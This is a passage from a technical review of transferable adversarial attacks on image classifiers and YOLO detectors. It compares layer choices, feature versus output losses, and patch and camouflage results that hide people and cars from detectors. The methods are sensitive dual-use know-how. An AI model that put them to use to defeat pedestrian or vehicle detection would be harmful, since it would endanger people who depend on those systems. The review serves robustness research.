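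Later layers, such as layer 6 of ResNet-18 with one of the two starting attacks, worked best against the source model. An attacker who tuned the layer for white-box success would therefore have chosen one too deep for the best transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks* (2022) reports the same pattern on Inception-v3, where attacks on the deepest layers were strongest against the source but transferred poorly.

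Huang and colleagues use two opposing effects to explain why attacks transfer best from middle layers. Deeper in the network, the first attack's direction comes closer to one that fools many models, and a linear approximation of the decision boundary becomes more accurate. But near the output, the source model's boundary is more linear than the boundary that different models share. They tested the second effect by adding three linear layers to the end of ResNet-18, once with nonlinear activations between them and once without. Transfer from the late layers fell less with the activations, as their explanation predicts.

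*Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) extends ILA by combining the feature changes from every step of the first attack. In its experiments, both methods worked better after 10 steps of the first attack than after 100, probably because later steps fit the source model more closely. The size of the feature changes at the attacked layer ranged from about 0 to over 100 across steps, but rescaling them all to the same length raised the success rate against VGG-19 only from 85.27% to 85.53%, or about eight images in 3,000. This test normalised across steps at a single layer, so it does not show how much normalising across layers matters.

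### Searching for a set of layers

In their 2020 paper on the feature hierarchy, Inkawhich and colleagues attack up to five layers of a classifier at once. At each layer, a small extra classifier estimates the probability $p_l$ that the feature map comes from an image of the target class $t$. The attacker raises

$$\sum_l \lambda_l\left[\,p_l(t)+\eta\,\frac{\|\phi_l(x+\delta)-\phi_l(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_l(x)\|_2}\right],\qquad \lambda_l=\frac1N$$

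where $N$ is the number of layers. A probability lies between 0 and 1 at any layer, and the second term measures the feature change relative to the clean features. Equal weights are therefore more reasonable here than for raw distances. The second term hardly affects the value of the objective, because $\eta$ was 0.00001 for ResNet-50, but it can still supply a gradient when the probabilities have saturated.

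Testing every set of five layers from ResNet-50's 14 candidates would take 2,002 trials. Inkawhich and colleagues instead used a greedy search, which takes 60. They found the best single layer, then the layer that best complemented it, and continued until they had five. They ran the search on 200 held-out images and measured success on one other classifier, DenseNet-121. Counting from the input, they selected layers 10, 5, 7, 11 and 4, in that order, so the first layer added was much earlier in the network than the best single layer.

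They then used the same layers to attack victim models that were not included in the search. The table shows the percentage of attacks that made each victim output the intended class.

| Layers attacked | DenseNet-121 (used in the search) | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4 | 13.6 | 17.1 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 28.4 | 22.9 | 22.0 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 26.1 | 22.9 | 11.8 |
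| 4 | 38.1 | 30.7 | 30.6 | 14.9 |
| 5 | 38.6 | 31.0 | 29.7 | 15.1 |

Going from one layer to five doubled the success rate on DenseNet-121 and raised it by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 on the other three classifiers. The chosen layers therefore also help on classifiers that were not used in choosing them. The fifth layer added almost nothing, and on ResNet-152 it slightly lowered the success rate.

Which layers the attacker adds matters more than how many. With DenseNet-121 as the source and ResNet-50 as the victim, adding the second and third layers raised the attack's success rate only from 20.4% to 22.2%. Adding the fourth layer, which is close to the output, raised it to 43.7%. When the objective already included an output loss, adding the fourth layer raised the rate only from 41.7% to 49.4%, evidently because a late layer and an output loss supply some of the same information.

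Adding the output loss to the five-layer attack from ResNet-50 raised targeted success on DenseNet-121 from 38.6% to 57.9%, but lowered the model's overall error rate from 94.2% to 90.9%. *TransRPN* also found that an output loss weakened transfer in an untargeted attack. The best weight for the output term therefore depends on whether the attacker wants a particular error or any error.

Inkawhich and colleagues also repeated the search, with the output loss included, on a ResNet-50 that they had trained on 15 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones. The best layers were 12, 11, 13, 10 and 9, all in the later part of the network. The two searches differed in more than the training data, but their results are a reason not to assume that layers that work well on one model will work well on another with the same architecture.

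### Multi-layer weighting on YOLOv3

The most direct evidence on layer choice in a YOLO detector comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MFA*. Their Multi-layer Feature-aware Attack computes a camouflage texture for a simulated car, and its aim is to stop detectors from finding the car. At each step, the attacker renders the textured car into a scene and runs YOLOv3 on the picture. Non-maximum suppression and a comparison with the correct boxes leave only the detections that matter. Let $P$ be their score, the product of objectness and class confidence. The attacker computes the gradient of $P$ with respect to every feature in the chosen maps, multiplies each gradient by the feature itself, and lowers the sum of the absolute values:

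$$L_{MFA}=\sum_{l}\sum_k\left|\frac{\partial P}{\partial \phi_{l,k}}\;\phi_{l,k}\right|$$

A second term, with a weight of 0.0001, keeps the texture smooth.

Multiplying a feature's activation by its gradient estimates how much the score would fall if the feature became zero. A feature with a value of 3 and a gradient of 0.2 contributes about 0.6. TFA averages its gradients into one weight per channel, whereas MFA keeps a separate gradient for every feature, so MFA can weight a channel's response on a car differently from its response on the road.

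The drawback of the absolute value is that MFA also pushes features that count against the detection towards zero. For example, a feature of 3 with a gradient of −0.2 has a product of −0.6, so pushing it to zero would raise the score by an estimated 0.6. Chen and colleagues describe the loss as pushing features against the direction in which the detector would correct them, but the formula does this only for features that support the detection.

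MFA has no per-layer coefficients. If the average absolute product were the same in all three maps of the earlier example, their shares would be 4:2:1 again. If that average were eight times larger in the coarsest map, because the score is more sensitive to each feature there, the shares would be 4:2:8. Unlike a raw distance, the product does not change when activations double and the next layer's filter weights halve, because the gradient also halves. But layers that account equally for a score can still have different totals. Contributions of +3 and −2 produce a net score of 1 and an MFA total of 5, while a single contribution of +1 produces the same net score but a total of 1. Layers where many contributions cancel out therefore gain influence.

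### The layer ablation

Chen and colleagues repeated the attack with different layers of YOLOv3 and tested the textures on ten other detectors. An attack succeeds if a detector that found the car before the attack then misses it or detects it wrongly. The table gives the average success rate in per cent for YOLOv3's three detection layers (called low, middle and high) and for the layer just before each one.

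| Layer attacked | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding layer | 57.07 | 75.28 | 63.65 |
| Detection layer | 79.78 | 84.06 | 64.88 |

Attacking one of the three detection layers yields 76.24% on average, attacking two yields 84.98%, and attacking all three yields 91.7%. These averages overstate the benefit of adding a second layer, because the middle layer alone reaches 84.06%, almost as much as the average pair. An attacker who already knew to use the middle layer would gain 7.6 points by adding the other two.

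Chen and colleagues offer three explanations: low layers have not yet learned meaningful features, high layers are too specific to the source model, and detection layers do better than the layers before them because they combine features from several sources. The ablation tests none of these directly, and YOLOv3's structure makes the first one doubtful. Chen and colleagues describe low-level features as having high resolution, so "low" presumably means the stride-8 map. That map is low only in the sense of being fine-grained, because the neck computes it last, after more layers than the other two maps.

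Object size could also explain much of the result. A box that YOLOv3 predicts at one scale gives no gradient in features used only for another scale. An attack on one detection layer may therefore ignore cars detected at the other two scales, while an attack on all three covers every car. The middle layer would then do best simply because it detects the most cars in these images. Comparing success rates for near and distant cars would test this.

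Relatively stronger smoothing could also explain some of the apparent weakness of single layers. Chen and colleagues found that raising the weight of the smoothness term from 0.0001 to 0.001, with all three layers under attack, lowered success from 91.70% to 78.64%. If one layer supplied a tenth of the total feature loss, attacking it alone with the smoothness weight still at 0.0001 would give the same balance between the two terms as the full attack at 0.001. Rescaling each layer's loss to the same size before the comparison would remove this effect.

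### Importance maps that change during the attack

MFA recomputes its gradients at every step, whereas other attacks compute an importance map once, from the clean image. A fixed map can become outdated as the attack changes the image. If a score equals the larger of two features, $A=4$ and $B=3$, its gradient is 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. An attack with a fixed map lowers $A$ to zero and leaves the score at 3. With an updated map, the weight moves to $B$ once $A$ falls below 3. Similarly, when an attack suppresses a detector's best box on a car, non-maximum suppression can keep the next best one. TFA can keep its weights fixed with less risk, because they describe the guide image, which never changes.

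An updated map can also disappear once MFA has removed every correct detection from a picture, because $P$ then has no gradient and the picture stops contributing to the texture. The confidence threshold determines when this happens. A car detected with confidence 0.30 still counts at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.35. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.35 lowered MFA's average success from 91.70% to 86.53%, probably because the attack no longer targeted weak detections that other detectors could still make confidently.

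He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Transferability via Feature-Momentum Adversarial Attack*, combine old and new importance maps in an attack on classifiers called FMAA. At step $t$, the attacker masks random pixels in 30 copies of the current image and averages the gradients $G_t$ at one layer. The new map is

$$\beta_{t+1}=\lambda\,\beta_t+\frac{G_t}{\|G_t\|_1}$$

and the attacker lowers the sum of the features weighted by $\beta_{t+1}$. Dividing by the sum of absolute gradients gives each step's map the same total size. As printed, the algorithm takes $G_t$ from the classifier's training loss, and the step would then make the classifier more accurate. The gradient has to come from the score of the correct class, or else the sign has to change.

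FMAA updates its map less than its description suggests. Its $\lambda$ is 1.1, so older maps gain weight over time. By the tenth and last step, the first map accounts for about 15% of the total and the newest for about 6%. In tests by He and colleagues, attacks that used only the newest map ($\lambda = 0$) transferred less well than those with $\lambda$ between 1.0 and 1.5. FMAA's advantage may therefore come from averaging many noisy estimates as much as from following changes in the image.

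FMAA's main baseline was the Feature Importance-aware Attack, which computes its map only once. With Inception-v3 as the source, FMAA fooled the eight other classifiers 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.5% for the fixed map. With VGG-16 as the source, the fixed map already fooled each victim more than 90% of the time, and the difference was small. The comparison does not isolate the value of updating the map, because FMAA also masks 40% of the pixels at the first step and 10% afterwards, and these rates affected its success.

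In layer tests by He and colleagues, attacks that used middle layers transferred best on both Inception-v3 and VGG-16, and the best layer combinations included middle layers. These findings agree with the other classifier results.

AFOG's learned map also changes during the attack, but it weights regions of the image, not layers. Yahn and colleagues report an improvement of up to 30.6% over versions without the map, but this result therefore doesn't show how to weight layers.

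### Weights tuned on the victim

An attacker who tries many layers and weights on a victim and reports the best result will overstate how well the attack transfers. One reason is chance. If 20 weightings all have a true success rate of 60% and the attacker tests each on a different set of 100 images, the best of them will score about 69% on average. Testing on more images reduces this error.

The second is that a weighting can work well against one victim and poorly against another, and tuning on more images does not correct this. Suppose three weightings succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time against victim A, and 60%, 55% and 45% of the time against victim B. An attacker who tunes on A picks the third and reports 70%, but against B it succeeds only 45% of the time, less often than either of the other two.

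Tuning on the victim also contradicts the usual reason for studying transfer, that the attacker cannot test on the victim freely. Inkawhich and colleagues avoid the problem by tuning on one classifier, DenseNet-121, and also reporting results on three others they did not tune on. ILA's rule does not use a victim at all.

Chen and colleagues chose MFA's layers by average success on the same ten detectors they report the final result on, so 91.7% probably somewhat overestimates success on a new detector. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole advantage of three layers over one, because the differences are large and averaged over ten quite varied detectors. It is a more serious concern for small differences, such as the one between 63.65% and 64.88% in the high layer. For YOLO models, it would be sensible to tune on one version and report results on others, preferably including a detector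 from outside the family, since successive Ultralytics versions share much of their design.

### Backbone, neck and newer YOLO versions

MFA's ablation does not show whether to attack the backbone or the neck, because it compares each detection layer only with the layer just before it. Ding and colleagues chose the backbone for OSFD because necks and heads vary greatly between detectors, while many detectors use similar or identical backbones. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (2023) supports this reasoning. In its tests, adversarial images transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone and different detection modules than between detectors with different backbones. In one detector, the backbone and detection modules were about the same size, at 23 and 20 million parameters, so the backbone's importance did not simply come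 from its size. These results show how transfer depends on the similarity between detectors, but they do not compare a backbone objective with a neck objective on the same pair of detectors.

No published work appears to include even an ablation like MFA's for newer YOLO versions. Recent papers on detector attacks have concentrated on output losses. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) uses YOLOv3 as its source model and compares four ways of combining box overlap, objectness and class score, but it doesn't compare feature layers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests victim models as recent as YOLOv9, but its ablation is on YOLOv5 and varies the terms of the output loss and their weights rather than feature layers.

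MFA's layer results may differ on these versions, which lack an objectness output, because MFA would have to compute its importance scores from the class score alone. On YOLOv3, using only the class score lowered MFA's average success from 91.7% to 83.92%, though the drop could be smaller in a detector trained without objectness. On YOLO26, the results could also depend on which of the two heads supplies $P$, since each could assign importance to different layers.

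## How well attacks transfer between YOLO detectors

A feature attack requires the attacker to choose a target, layers and weights, which is worthwhile only if the attack transfers better than one computed from the detector's outputs. Most recent measurements of how output attacks transfer between YOLO versions use visible patches on people, and a few use small changes to every pixel. The two types need separate baselines because their pixel limits differ, and because a patch has to work on many photographs while a small perturbation is usually computed for one. All the attacks below use only output losses.

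### Patches across 28 real-time detectors

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*. They trained ten patches on each of 28 detectors and tested all 280 patches on every detector. The detectors were several sizes of YOLOv7, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLOv10, along with YOLO-NAS (another YOLO variant) and RT-DETR (a transformer-based detector outside the YOLO family). All used their official weights, trained on COCO.

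Each patch began as 256 × 256 pixels of random noise. During training, it was pasted onto people in photographs from the INRIA Person dataset, with random changes of size, colour, angle and perspective, and adjusted to lower the detector's highest score. For YOLOv7 this was the highest objectness score, and for most of the others the highest class score. YOLOv10 has two heads, like YOLO26, so the loss added the highest score from each. All these scores were taken before the sigmoid, which avoids the saturation that affects some output losses. Two further loss terms kept the patch smooth and its colours valid.

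For testing, Bayer and colleagues centred the patch on each person and made its sides three quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's bounding box. They measured how far mAP fell on the INRIA test set and on COCO images of people. They published the results as heat maps without numbers in the cells, so readers can rank the results but not compare them exactly.

Patches from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models did the most damage across detectors, and those models were also the most resistant to patches from other versions. Within a version, larger models usually produced better patches. The weakest patches came from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models.

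Most other groups' patches harmed YOLO-NAS more than patches trained on YOLO-NAS did. A patch that barely works on the detector it was trained on has little effect to transfer, so the poor transfer from YOLO-NAS may reflect poor optimisation as much as differences between detectors.

Simply covering part of a person can also lower mAP. Random-noise patches had a negligible effect on INRIA but a much larger one on COCO, so the drops on COCO overstate the effect of the optimised pattern. Plain mid-grey patches affected every network. Bayer and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training, which often pads images with the same grey, but they did not test this.

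### From YOLOv3 to other versions

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports transfer results for individual pairs of detectors. For each of the ten most confident candidate boxes, its attack, P³A, multiplies the objectness, the person score and the overlap with the largest person in the image. It then lowers the largest of these products. The patches are trained on INRIA photographs, and the results are averaged over eight other datasets, seven of them of driving scenes. The detector's boxes on the clean images serve as the correct answers, so mAP without a patch is 100 by definition.

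The full test uses eight detectors as both sources and victims. The table gives mAP for four of them.

| Patch from | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 81.74 | 87.61 | 86.81 | 83.15 |
| YOLOv2 | 12.83 | 16.45 | 55.13 | 56.35 |
| YOLOv3 | 29.72 | 22.30 | 58.70 | 51.26 |
| YOLOv4 | 28.04 | 30.56 | 62.58 | 60.36 |
| YOLOv5 | 38.64 | 44.40 | 64.08 | 54.40 |

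A random patch lowers these detectors' mAP by 12 to 18 points, and every optimised patch lowers it much more. The YOLOv3 patch left YOLOv8 at 56.98 and YOLO11 at 41.92, so a newer detector is not necessarily harder to attack. Patches from all eight sources left YOLO11 with a lower mAP than YOLOv4, YOLOv5 or YOLOv8. Even the patch optimised on YOLOv5 left YOLO11 slightly lower (51.85) than YOLOv5 itself (54.40). But there are no random-patch results for YOLOv8 or YOLO11, so part of the difference could come from how well each detects people whose torsos are covered.

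The baseline depends heavily on which output attack is used. Among patches trained on YOLOv2 and tested on YOLOv3, AdvPatch, a method from 2019, left mAP at 78.53, not far below the result for a random pattern. DePatch left it at 55.94, T-SEA at 32.22 and P³A at 16.45. Bayer and colleagues followed the 2019 procedure, so their heat maps probably understate what a recent output attack can do. Beating only AdvPatch would not show that feature attacks transfer better than output attacks.

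### Why one direction works better than the other

The YOLOv3 patch leaves YOLOv4 at 58.70, while the YOLOv4 patch leaves YOLOv3 at 30.56. It would be easy to conclude that YOLOv4 has learned something that covers YOLOv3's features but not the reverse. A simpler explanation is that some detectors resist all patches and some produce better ones. If $m(A\to B)$ is the mAP of victim $B$ under a patch from source $A$, we can write

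$$m(A\to B)=\mu+s_A+v_B+r_{AB}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_A$ describes the source, $v_B$ describes the victim, and $r_{AB}$ is whatever is peculiar to the pair. The difference between the two directions is then

$$m(A\to B)-m(B\to A)=(v_B-v_A)+(s_A-s_B)+(r_{AB}-r_{BA})$$

We can estimate the first two terms for YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 from the other six detectors in the P³A test. When the same patch from a third detector attacks both, YOLOv4 keeps an average of 31.8 points more mAP than YOLOv3, with a range of 19.7 to 38.7. When patches from both attack a third detector, YOLOv3's patch lowers its mAP by an average of 6.6 points more. Subtracting the second average from the first predicts a difference of 25.2 points between the two directions of transfer. The actual difference is 28.1 points, so only about three points remain for effects specific to the pair.

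Most of this asymmetry therefore comes from YOLOv4's resistance to attack. The resistance is specific to optimised patterns, because random patches leave the two detectors almost equal. YOLOv4 also resists its own patch, which leaves it at 62.58 and does less damage than the patches from YOLOv2 and YOLOv3.

The asymmetry also depends on the metric. The P³A paper introduces a stricter success rate, which counts an image only if at least one person has no predicted box overlapping them. By this measure, the YOLOv3 patch succeeds on YOLOv4 in 36.82% of images and the YOLOv4 patch succeeds on YOLOv3 in 41.29%. These rates differ by only 4.5 percentage points, while the gap in mAP is large. This is probably because patches often make YOLOv3 draw several badly placed boxes on one person, which sharply lowers mAP without hiding the person.

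The stricter measure can reverse the ranking of source detectors. Against YOLOv3, the YOLOv2 patch results in a much lower mAP than the YOLOv4-tiny patch (16.45 against 40.64), but the YOLOv4-tiny patch hides someone completely in more images (56.73% against 50.24%).

### The TriPatch matrix

TriPatch, the attack in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, lowers the average confidence of the boxes that contain people, the overlap between those boxes and the true boxes, and the overlap among the most confident predictions. Another loss term controls the patch's colours and smoothness. The paper says the method also attacks feature extraction, but its formulas contain only boxes, confidences and pixel values.

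The paper tests how well attacks transfer between eight detectors on INRIA and COCO, again treating the detections on clean images as correct. The table below covers five of the detectors, and each cell gives mAP on INRIA, then on COCO.

| | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 12.0 / 1.3 | 21.6 / 26.3 | 10.9 / 8.0 | 18.4 / 12.3 | 22.2 / 14.7 |
| YOLOv4 | 10.6 / 5.4 | 18.9 / 11.3 | 5.7 / 3.2 | 16.7 / 8.7 | 20.3 / 10.3 |
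| YOLOv5 | 13.4 / 8.3 | 31.9 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 3.6 | 19.9 / 11.9 | 23.5 / 13.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 14.8 / 9.2 | 33.3 / 19.3 | 8.9 / 5.9 | 7.4 / 2.8 | 25.7 / 8.2 |
| YOLOv9 | 13.3 / 8.5 | 31.6 / 17.7 | 7.8 / 4.9 | 12.4 / 6.5 | 7.0 / 2.5 |

The direction of transfer is unclear because the published table labels its columns as the source models, but the accompanying text describes them as the victims. YOLOv4 is a poor source if the labels are right, or a resistant victim, as in the P³A results, if the text is right. The P³A results don't show which reading is correct. YOLOv2 has the lowest column of INRIA figures in the full TriPatch table, which fits either reading because YOLOv2 was both the strongest source and one of the easier victims for P³A.

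Patches made on one model in the table and tested on another cut mAP from 100 to between 5.7 and 33.3 on INRIA, and to between 3.2 and 26.3 on COCO. Transfer also depends on the direction. Between YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 on INRIA, mAP falls to 25.7 in one direction and 12.4 in the other.

The paper says the attacks generally work better on INRIA, but 55 of the 64 cells in the full table have a lower mAP on COCO. It doesn't report results for a random or grey patch, and Bayer and colleagues found that such patches matter more on COCO. Comparing the figures with P³A's doesn't show which attack is better. The figures look much stronger, but the P³A tests mostly use driving scenes, where people are small and a patch on them covers few pixels.

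### A camouflage pattern from one source

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tests newer victim detectors, including YOLO11 and YOLOv12. A Voronoi diagram divides an area into cells, each containing the points closest to one seed. The attack gives 256 seeds colours from a fixed camouflage palette and adjusts only their positions. It trains the pattern on the clothes of computer-generated people to lower the highest person scores from both heads of YOLOv10b.

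The paper measures how much lower COCO-style average precision (on a scale from 0 to 1) is with optimised patterns than with random patterns in the same colours, which removes the effect of simply wearing camouflage. The mean drop was about 0.37 across five palettes and detectors from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. On YOLOv10b, the detector used to optimise the patterns, the drop was 0.32 to 0.43 with the original backgrounds and 0.35 to 0.51 with new ones, so much of the effect carried over to other models.

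The mean drop varied widely between victim models, from 0.51 for YOLOv10s and 0.50 for YOLOv9s to 0.27 for YOLOv12n and only 0.18 for YOLOv9e, a large model. YOLOv12n's small drop does not necessarily mean that it is robust. According to the paper, the smallest model of a version scores about 0.20 lower than the largest on the random patterns, so its score has less room to fall. For example, if a small model's score fell from 0.50 to 0.20 and a large one's from 0.70 to 0.35, the large model would have the bigger drop (0.35 against 0.30), but the small one would have lost a greater share of its accuracy (60% against 50%).

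The area the pattern covers may also matter. In a separate experiment, patterns trained on INRIA and pasted inside people's boxes lowered AP on COCO by only 0.02 to 0.06. That experiment also used different images for training and testing, so coverage may not explain the whole gap. YOLOv10b was the only source model, so the study cannot show whether attacks transfer as well from other detectors to YOLOv10b.

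### Small perturbations and anchor-free detectors

Transfer looks much weaker when the attacker makes small changes to every pixel. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdvYOLO*, tested this on aerial and satellite photographs with a budget of 20/255 and 25 steps. They define success as the share of the victim's clean mAP that the attack removes:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=1-\frac{\mathrm{mAP}_{attack}}{\mathrm{mAP}_{clean}}$$

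A rate of 25% therefore means that the victim keeps three quarters of its accuracy.

Dai and colleagues first used YOLOv4 and the original YOLOv5, which have anchors, to attack anchor-free versions of YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and YOLO11. Transfer was poor, and they conclude that the differing structures form an "insurmountable barrier" between the two kinds of detector. Their second test casts doubt on anchors as the explanation, because transfer was still poor when both the source and victim models were anchor-free. The same attack removed nearly 99% of mAP on the source but less than 25% on any other model.

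A better output attack, by Dai and colleagues, had a much larger effect. Their source model, AdvYOLO, runs the C3, C2f and C3k2 blocks of YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 side by side and merges their results. Their term "feature fusion" refers to this architecture. The attack's objective is still a sum of class and box losses, with the box loss comparing every candidate box with every real object. The attack also accumulates gradients over steps and smooths them so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts slightly.

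With these changes, the average success rate on the victim models was 67.53% on NWPU VHR-10, an aerial dataset, and 90.71% on HRSC2016, an aerial dataset of ships. An attack on an ensemble of separate YOLOv5, YOLOv8 and YOLO11 models came within one percentage point of these rates. Beating only the basic method's 25% would therefore be weak evidence that a feature attack is the better choice.

The perturbation budget matters almost as much. On NWPU VHR-10, the average rate was 37.80% with a budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, 67.65% with 20 and 82.40% with 30. The usual budget of 8 would presumably give less than 38%.

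### Possible causes of unequal transfer

Shared training data is the cause of transfer with the most direct evidence. Staff and colleagues, whose work Bayer and colleagues summarise, varied how much detectors' training sets overlapped, attacked the detectors with TOG, and found that attacks transferred more when the overlap was greater. Every detector in Bayer's comparison had COCO weights, so shared data may have raised transfer between all of them, but it cannot explain why attacks transferred better between some pairs than others.

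Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of training data and architecture on transfer. They took a large and a small model from each of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 and trained all six on seven combinations of three ship datasets. They then used each of the 42 resulting models to attack all 42, including itself, for a total of 1,764 attacks. All the attacks used TOG's fabrication loss and small perturbations. In 252 of them, the source and victim models share an architecture but not a data combination, and in 210 they share a data combination but not an architecture. In 432, the two models have no ship dataset in common.

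Manasut and colleagues report that the attack transfers, but that perturbed images can sometimes raise a victim model's score. The models in every pair still share some training data, because they start from weights trained on COCO. Two detectors trained on different ship photographs may therefore still have early features learned from the same everyday images.

The evidence on backbone blocks is less direct. Dai and colleagues attribute weak transfer to the differences between C3, C2f and C3k2 blocks, and the success of their merged source model, AdvYOLO, fits that explanation. But AdvYOLO also differs from each single-source model in size and trained weights, and three of the victim model families use blocks that it contains. Testing the effect of the blocks separately would require changing only the block type and training several copies of each network.

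No study here tests anchors separately either. In the closest case, an attack from the original YOLOv5 failed to transfer to its anchor-free version, which has a similar backbone design but a different head. However, the two networks also have different backbone weights. A clean test would train both kinds of head on the same frozen backbone. For patches, differences in anchor use evidently don't always prevent transfer, because the P³A patch from YOLOv3, which has anchors, did more damage to anchor-free YOLO11 than to YOLOv5.

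Changing the input size can weaken an attack even on a single detector, as with TOG, but none of the newer comparisons between YOLO versions varies input size separately. The P³A paper tests a related factor, the size of people relative to the frame. It pads some training photographs to 1,920 × 1,920 pixels, which leaves the people unchanged but makes them a smaller part of the picture. With Faster R-CNN as the source, transfer generally improved as the share of padded images rose, though the results fluctuated when nearly all were padded.

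Model capacity is easier to isolate, because Ultralytics and others publish the same version at several scales with the same training data. Bayer and colleagues found that larger sources usually produced better patches. The P³A results do not repeat this pattern. Across the six victims the two sources share, YOLOv3's patches left an average mAP of 44.6 and YOLOv3-tiny's left 45.1. For YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny, the averages were 42.4 and 40.7, so the smaller source did slightly better. However, the tiny models differ from the full ones in more than scale. YOLOv3-tiny, for instance, replaces many convolutional layers with pooling.

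A victim detector's size has no consistent effect on how well it resists transferred attacks. Large YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models resisted Bayer's patches best, and YOLOv9e resisted the Voronoi pattern far better than YOLOv9s. Under Dai's small perturbations, however, the medium-sized YOLOv5 and YOLO11 models lost more accuracy than the small ones. Dai and colleagues suggest that redundant capacity or insufficient training may be the reason, but caution that one dataset cannot confirm this. Larger models may also resist patches better but be more vulnerable to small perturbations, though no study has tested both attacks on the same pair of models.

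## Whether feature objectives improve transfer

A fair test of the two kinds of objective would change the loss and keep the source model, pixel budget, number of steps and random image transformations the same. Ding and colleagues come closest in their tests of OSFD, which pushes a backbone's features away from an amplified copy of the clean ones. They compared it with TOG, which raises the detector's training loss, and older feature attacks with the same budget. Comparisons that use camouflage on cars or clothing differ in much more than the loss.

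### OSFD against TOG

Ding and colleagues randomly chose 2,000 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012 and resized them to 800 × 800 pixels. Each attack ran for 200 steps with a perturbation budget of 5/255, smaller than the common 8/255. They computed the attacks on four source models and tested each resulting set of images on seven other detectors. All the detectors had COCO weights, and the scores below are COCO-style mAP in per cent.

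Every attack used MIM, which accumulates gradients over the steps. All but one also used DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. The exception was a version of OSFD that used OSFD's own rotation, resizing and blur instead.

The test includes one transfer from YOLOv3 to a YOLO detector with a different design, the anchor-free YOLOX from 2021. YOLOX scored 71.7 on clean images, 39.5 under TOG and 24.3 under NRDM, the attack that moves features away from the clean ones in any direction. It scored 12.2 under OSFD with DIM and 11.4 under OSFD with its own transformations. TOG had lowered YOLOv3 to 0.4, so it lost most of its effect in transfer.

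The next table shows the average score of the seven victims for each source. On clean images, these averages are between 61.6 and 63.6. VFNet is an anchor-free one-stage detector. NAA and RPA are feature attacks that weight each feature by gradients of the output.

| Attack | From YOLOv3 | From VFNet | From Faster R-CNN | From Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG (output loss) | 37.3 | 21.5 | 13.0 | 12.3 |
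| NRDM | 27.2 | 13.8 | 14.7 | 12.3 |
| FDA | 32.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 43.7 |
| NAA | 31.6 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| RPA | 29.4 | 10.9 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| OSFD with DIM | 15.0 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| OSFD with its own transformations | 11.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

OSFD beats TOG from every source, even when both use DIM. But attacking features does not always transfer better than attacking outputs. NRDM beats TOG on all seven victims when YOLOv3 or VFNet is the source, but TOG beats NRDM on all seven when Faster R-CNN is the source. From Mask R-CNN, NRDM does better on four victims and TOG on three, and their averages are equal. Ding and colleagues write that TOG generally transfers less well than NRDM from the four models, but this is true only of YOLOv3 and VFNet.

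The results of the other feature attacks are just as uneven. FDA, which lowers above-average activations and raises the rest, does much better than TOG when VFNet is the source model and much worse when Mask R-CNN is. NRDM, FDA, NAA and RPA were each compared with TOG on four source models. The feature attack has the better average in 12 of these 16 comparisons, ties in one and loses in three.

NRDM differs from OSFD with DIM only in lacking the amplified reference. Comparing TOG with NRDM therefore shows roughly the effect of attacking features instead of outputs, and comparing NRDM with OSFD shows the effect of the amplified reference. With YOLOv3 as the source, switching to features lowers the average by 10.1 points, and adding the amplified reference lowers it by another 12.2. With Faster R-CNN, switching to features raises the average by 1.7 points, and adding the reference lowers it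 by 8.9. The amplified reference helps more than the switch to features for all four sources, so the direction in which an attack pushes the features evidently matters more than whether it attacks features at all.

### Source models and shared backbones

The choice of source can matter more than either step. TOG leaves YOLOX at 39.5 when the source is YOLOv3 but at 17.0 when the source is Mask R-CNN, which in this test has a Swin Transformer backbone. Keeping YOLOv3 as the source and switching from TOG to NRDM leaves YOLOX at 24.3, so changing the source to Mask R-CNN helps more than changing the attack. OSFD also benefits little from a source in the YOLO family. With its own transformations, it leaves YOLOX at 11.4 from YOLOv3, 11.9 from VFNet and 11.3 from Mask R-CNN.

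Shared backbones make the comparison harder to interpret. VFNet and three of the victims, YOLOF, FCOS and DETR, have ResNet-50 backbones, and Faster R-CNN has the deeper ResNet-101. If output attacks fail mainly because they fit the source's head too closely, NRDM should have its clearest advantage between detectors with similar backbones and different heads. This holds when VFNet is the source, where NRDM leaves DETR at 1.9 and TOG leaves it at 4.6. But when Faster R-CNN is the source, TOG leaves the four ResNet-50 detectors between 2.4 and 5.8, and NRDM leaves them between 3.4 and 6.5. An output loss can evidently transfer to quite different heads when the backbones are related.

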